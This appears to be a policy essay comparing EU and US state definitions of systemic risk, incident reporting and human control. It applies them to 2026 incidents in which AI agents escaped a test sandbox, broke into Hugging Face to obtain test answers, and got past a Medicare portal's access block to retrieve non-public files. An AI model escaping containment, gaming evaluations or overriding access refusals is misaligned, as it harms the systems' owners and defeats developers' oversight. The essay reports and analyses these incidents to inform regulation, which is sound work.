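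The other definitions would have been much less useful. Under the AI Act, a provider could argue that the danger is not specific to the most advanced models, because weaker image tools can produce the same kind of images. The images are not a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53 because they fit none of its three pathways. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026, but relied on other state laws, including those on intimate images and child abuse material.

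The Grok case therefore supports using a list of named harms rather than a general definition based on capability. It offers less evidence about how to prevent those harms. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess such features in advance, yet the images still spread for weeks before the Commission opened its case.

### The first months of the AI Act's model rules

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models date only from 2 August 2026. If its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which may limit what the Commission can do about those models.

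The AI Office's requests of 29 August divide in much the same way as the platform cases. The Office could see from companies' websites which ones had not published a summary of their training data. Its other requests, such as those about security, concern work whose quality somebody has to judge.

The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show that the Office can start making inquiries without settling every dispute about Article 3(65). The questions are not findings of breach, and it would be unfair to count them as successes or failures. The Office will probably need a firmer reading of "specific to the high-impact capabilities" when it first tells a company that its risk assessment left something out, because the company's easiest defence is that the omitted risk was not systemic.

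If the Office follows the pattern of the platform cases, its first fines will be for missing summaries or wrong answers to its questions. Such fines are useful because a regulator cannot judge conduct it knows nothing about, but they would not show that the rules make models safer.

### One developer under four laws

Differing definitions also cost money, though perhaps less than companies suggest. Suppose an American developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. The EU presumes the model has systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois impose no duties for it because it is below their threshold of 10^26 operations.

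In 2028 the developer releases a second model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and all four laws apply. The developer's staff test whether the model could help with a biological attack. EU law requires them to compare the result with less advanced models and consider the effect on the EU market. The three state laws require them to estimate whether an attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. The staff also test whether the model can manipulate voters, a risk that the EU's Code names but the state laws do not.

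Suppose four laws accept the same tests, which take 6,000 hours, and each law needs another 400 hours of writing and legal advice, for a total of 7,600 hours. With one shared definition and one report, the total would be 6,400 hours, so the differences between the laws add 1,200 hours, or about 16% of the 7,600. If each government required its own tests, the total would rise to 25,600 hours. Repeating tests would therefore waste much more time than describing the same tests in four ways.

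The extra tests for manipulation take time that the states' laws would not require, but they examine a danger that those laws do not cover. A company that calls the tests duplication is therefore arguing for the narrower law.

If thieves steal the second model's parameters, the EU's Code expects a report within five days, even if nobody is hurt. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. Officials in Brussels could therefore learn of a theft that the developer need not report to officials in Sacramento, although the thieves might use the model in either place.

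The deadlines differ too. After a death that the model caused, the Code allows 10 days for a first report and California generally allows 15, while New York will allow 72 hours once the company determines that an incident has occurred. The developer can handle this by working to the shortest deadline, but differences in what it has to admit are harder to handle. A lawyer who knows that four governments will read each other's documents may advise the company to say as little as possible in all of them, which would leave every government with worse information.

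### Guidance, technical standards, presumptions and recognition

Guidance is the quickest way to make a term clearer, because officials can revise it without a new law. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models explain in some detail how to count compute. Guidance is weaker when officials are themselves unsure what a term means. Palumbo finds that the Commission's guidelines on elections under the Digital Services Act assume a common understanding of systemic risk and offer no theory of it. Guidance also adds to the discretion that worries Palumbo, because the same body writes it and imposes the fines.

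A technical standard could specify which questions to put to a model, how many times, and how to report the results, so that the Office could compare two companies' figures. This would partly solve the convergence problem that Loi and colleagues describe. But the standard would not settle how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question even when engineers answer it. Carey's worry about the Code also applies here, because companies help to write technical standards and will find it easier to include what they already measure.

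A presumption that a company can rebut combines a rule with a standard. The test in the earlier example cost €6 million to write. A presumption might cost only €3 million extra, because lawmakers would not have to foresee every exception. If there were 36 cases, the 30 easy ones would cost €50,000 each, and the six in which a company contested the presumption would cost €250,000 each.

| Approach | Extra writing cost | Cost of 36 cases | Total |
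|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard | None | €9.0 million | €9.0 million |
| Fixed rule | €6.0 million | €1.8 million | €7.8 million |
| Presumption with exceptions | €3.0 million | €3.0 million | €6.0 million |

The presumption is cheapest here because most cases are easy. If companies contested all 36, it would cost €12 million and be the worst choice. The AI Act keeps costs down by requiring the provider's arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated", which discourages weak challenges. But if the Commission never accepts a challenge, the presumption is in practice a fixed rule.

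Lawmakers could use presumptions for duties as well as for coverage. A law on automated decisions might presume that a bank's human review was not meaningful if its reviewers approved more than nine in ten planted errors. The bank could still show that the planted errors were unrealistic, or that its reviewers did better on real cases. This would give banks notice and put the burden of proof on the bank, which has the records, rather than on the applicant.

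Under mutual recognition, one regulator accepts work that a company has done for another regulator. The EU does this between its own laws when it presumes that a platform's risk management under the Digital Services Act also meets the corresponding duties in the AI Act. California allows its emergency services office to accept federal incident reporting in place of state reporting if the federal requirements are at least as strict.

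Recognition would be easiest among California, New York and Illinois, whose definitions of catastrophic risk are nearly identical. New York could accept the audit that Illinois requires as evidence that a developer follows its framework. Recognition between the EU and the states would have to be narrower. If California accepted a whole EU risk assessment, it would be relying on a judgement about the EU market that its own law does not require. It could instead accept only the test results and decide for itself whether they indicated a risk of more than 50 casualties. The developer would then not have to repeat 6,000 hours of work.

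## The two terms applied to AI agents that exceed their instructions

Even if California accepted test results from Brussels, officials in the two places could disagree about how to classify a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in raised the question of whether a very capable model had endangered others, which concerns systemic risk, and whether anyone was in control of it, which concerns meaningful human control. These questions overlap in EU law because loss of human control is one of the systemic risks.

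### Loss of control as a systemic risk

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers must always assess this risk. A provider therefore has to decide what control means before it can finish assessing systemic risk. Companies will rarely lose control if it only means being able to switch a model off, but they may lose it quite often if it also means that the model keeps to the purpose people gave it.

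The Code's wording leaves out much of what people usually mean by meaningful human control. It does not mention what people must know or who must answer for the result, both of which Article 36 included in 2013. A company that could shut down a model at any moment but had no idea what it was doing might still be in control under the Code. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the overseer be able to understand a system as well as stop it.

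The word "or" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people lose control as soon as they can no longer do one of the three things, or only when they can do none of them. Agents that ignore their instructions but stop when somebody cuts the power are out of control only on the first reading. That reading makes more sense for a risk assessment, because a company that waited until it had lost all three abilities would be unable to respond.

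### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several models, during internal tests of their cybersecurity skills, got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only for internal research.

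The agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found that its other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected.

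Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the event, but only for the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI, the actor in Bovens's terms, chose which part of its conduct the outsiders would examine, so their analysis is weaker evidence about the weeks before 7 July.

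### Whether the AI Act covers a test

The European Commission has already described AI incidents in terms of control. Its page on the AI Act's scientific panel says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about "incidents of loss of control of models" (European Commission). At the meeting, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, mentioned incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

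The break-in also fits the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models. An older model could hardly have done this, and the risk grows as models get better at working alone. OpenAI's best objection rests on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who say this exemption puts tests out of the Commission's reach.

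A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official thought had happened with Hugging Face. This is a sensible policy, because the exemption is much easier to justify when a test endangers nobody outside the laboratory. Its legal basis is less secure. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase suggests a test meant to run in the real world, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test contained.

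The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that is already on sale. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the unreleased model. If customers in the EU could already buy GPT-5.6 Sol, the Commission could argue that OpenAI's duties for that model had begun. OpenAI could still point out that the break-in happened about three weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

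### Serious incidents and critical safety incidents

Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
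- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The break-in fits the last of these best, though an intrusion into servers that their owner can repair may not count as "serious harm to property". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this event but that companies may not have to report future ones. The definition also refers to AI systems, while the reporting duty falls on the providers of models. This made no difference for OpenAI, which had built both the model and the agents. If another company had built the agents, it might have known what they did without having this duty to report it.

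State laws in California, New York and Illinois use the term "critical safety incident" and define it identically, but only California's law was in force in July. The term covers four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model, if this causes injury or death; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model, if this causes injury or death; and certain kinds of deception. Since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, only the deception category could apply.

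For that, a model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the first two conditions are arguable. On the first, the agents did try to pass a test with answers they had taken, but they may simply have used every means available. On the second, the test was designed to elicit hacking skills, not an attack on a real company. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because an intrusion with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

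They conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the break-in. They also object that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether the risk has increased, until they have the information a report would contain. This objection is strong because a developer that investigated less would have less reason to think it had to report.

### One event under each definition

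The agents' behaviour fits California's definition of catastrophic risk more closely than the harm they caused. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, which match two of the definition's three pathways. But the Attorney General would have to argue that harm above the law's threshold was foreseeable, and an attack on a website's servers doesn't establish that.

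By the four criteria from Hacker and colleagues (scale, collective harm, irreversibility and cascading effects), the Hugging Face incident looks like a near miss. Many developers rely on what Hugging Face hosts, so a tampered model could have spread to thousands of products, but as far as is known, nothing spread. The case for calling the risk systemic is stronger when incidents are considered together. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Even if each incident is small, so many failures from one developer's models can indicate a common weakness.

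OpenAI's staff and agents together failed the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The staff wanted to measure the agents' skill, and copied answers are useless for that. They also had good reason to keep the test away from other companies. The agents responded to neither reason, and the people monitoring them did not correct this in time.

The tracing condition is harder to assess. The warning signs suggest that somebody at OpenAI could have understood the danger, but it is not publicly clear whether that person also accepted responsibility for it and could have stopped the tests. An executive's later apology would not be enough, because the condition requires someone to have been ready to take responsibility beforehand.

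The weapons rules do not apply because nobody was using the agents as weapons in an armed conflict. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and an agent being tested in a laboratory is not on the high-risk list merely because it is dangerous.

In the table, "analysis" means that the entry applies a definition to the published facts and cites no authority confirming that application.

| Definition | Does the break-in fit? | Basis | What would follow |
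|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | Yes, as loss of control, if the Act covers an escaped test | Authority: the Commission describes such events as loss of control, and one of its officials says the Act applies | Duty to assess and reduce the risk; information requests; possibly an evaluation or a fine |
| AI Act, serious incident | Probably, as harm to property | Analysis; Herbosch also considers it reportable | A report to the AI Office |
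| Connected-system criteria | A near miss on its own; stronger with the other incidents | Analysis | Nothing |
| California, catastrophic risk | The behaviour fits, the scale probably doesn't | Analysis | Nothing for the event itself; a penalty if the developer broke its own framework |
| California, critical safety incident | Arguably not | Analysis by Arnold and Llerena | Nothing; if it did fit, a short report |
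| Tracking | Control failed | Analysis | Nothing directly; possible evidence of negligence |
| Tracing | Unclear | Analysis | Nothing directly; possible evidence of who was responsible |
| Weapons rules | Outside their scope | Analysis | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Outside its scope | Analysis | Nothing |

### What the Commission has done

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews. By mid-October the office had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

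On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, a duty to report known incidents will not cover some of the worst failures of control, because nobody has noticed them.

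Other cases suggest that companies and officials haven't settled what is serious enough to report. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki for programmers and made more than 15,000 edits, according to Benin Web TV's *l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that the company filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The article also notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be.

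The Commission could make reporting easier by interpreting broadly which intrusions count as reportable incidents. It already tells companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company unsure whether an intrusion counts would then have little to lose by reporting it.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself, but Australia's government did not notice when an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way in and retrieved non-public files. These included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

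Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
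| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare read the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public on 24 September and complained about the delay. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the incident's impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A taskforce is looking at whether anyone committed a crime. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* explains that computer intrusion is illegal in Australia, but a prosecutor might have to show that a person intended it. OpenAI says its models did things the company did not intend.

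The EU and Californian reporting duties would probably not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. If the portal had been in Europe, OpenAI could have argued that nobody was hurt, no infrastructure stopped working and the property damage was trivial. California's duty probably did not apply either, because the intrusion caused no injury or catastrophe and the agent had not obviously deceived OpenAI. Yet a report mattered most in this case, because the victim had no other way to find out. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

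New York's 72-hour deadline starts only when the company identifies an incident. If the rule had covered this incident, OpenAI would have had until about 15 August to report it, nearly four weeks before it sent the email. The rule would not have affected the first 54 days, when OpenAI may not have known about the incident. Addressing that period would require a separate duty to look for such incidents.

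Arnold and Llerena would require a short report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. Developers would not have to decide first whether the event involved deception or loss of control. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures and let companies combine less urgent events in periodic reports. The Medicare incident would clearly qualify. Officials might receive hundreds of reports about harmless events, but they could sort these fairly quickly, and they need reports to assess events they would not otherwise know about. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

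### Control without approving each action

A person could not have approved the agents' actions at Hugging Face one by one. At 30 seconds each, 17,600 actions would take about 147 hours, or nearly four working weeks, and the attack was over in days. Checking whole test runs would be quicker but tedious, because incidents are rare. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own runs and found three incidents, roughly one in 47,000. At that rate, someone who checked 100 runs a day would typically go well over a year between incidents, and reviewers tend to stop looking carefully long before that.

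Proposals from 2025 and 2026 therefore place human control elsewhere, starting with limits on what an agent may do. A developer could limit which systems an agent may enter, how long it may run and how many copies may run at once, much as the December 2025 draft did for autonomous weapons. The experiment on permission policies weakly supports setting such rules in advance.

The two OpenAI incidents expose different weaknesses in such limits. In July, the boundary was clear but did not hold. A limit should therefore count as control only if someone independent has tried to break it. The AI Office seems to agree, since it asked in its requests whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Medicare agent needed the internet for its research, so the useful limit was on its conduct. It should have stopped when the portal refused it.

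Logs are necessary but give no control by themselves. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing the records of billions of runs after the fact. It says it is spending more than $500,000 a day having its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases. The logs let OpenAI explain itself to a parliament, which is valuable, but they did not stop the agent in June. Using models to search the logs also carries a risk that Kim and colleagues identified, in which one model overlooks the mistakes another would make.

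The power to stop agents is more useful, but only if somebody notices the problem early. A rough measure of what can happen in the meantime is:

Actions before a stop = number of agents × actions per minute × minutes to notice and stop

If 700 agents each take two actions a minute and their operator needs half an hour to react, they will take 42,000 actions before the operator does. To keep the total below 1,000, the operator would have to react within about 43 seconds or run no more than 16 agents. A regulator could set such a limit without defining "meaningful", and a company could work out beforehand whether it complied. Because a harmless search and an intrusion would each count as one action, a sensible rule would set a lower limit for agents with hacking skills or reduced safeguards.

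Somebody also has to be responsible for using that power. The Code already requires providers to assign an owner to each risk, so the AI Office could ask who that person is. That person would need to see and understand the warning signs, and have the authority to halt a test that the company wanted to finish. Without that authority, she would be what Elish called a "moral crumple zone". She should also have a duty to warn the people affected. Kwon said OpenAI had waited to contact them because it wanted to learn more of the facts, and that it had since learned to tell people sooner, even with partial information.
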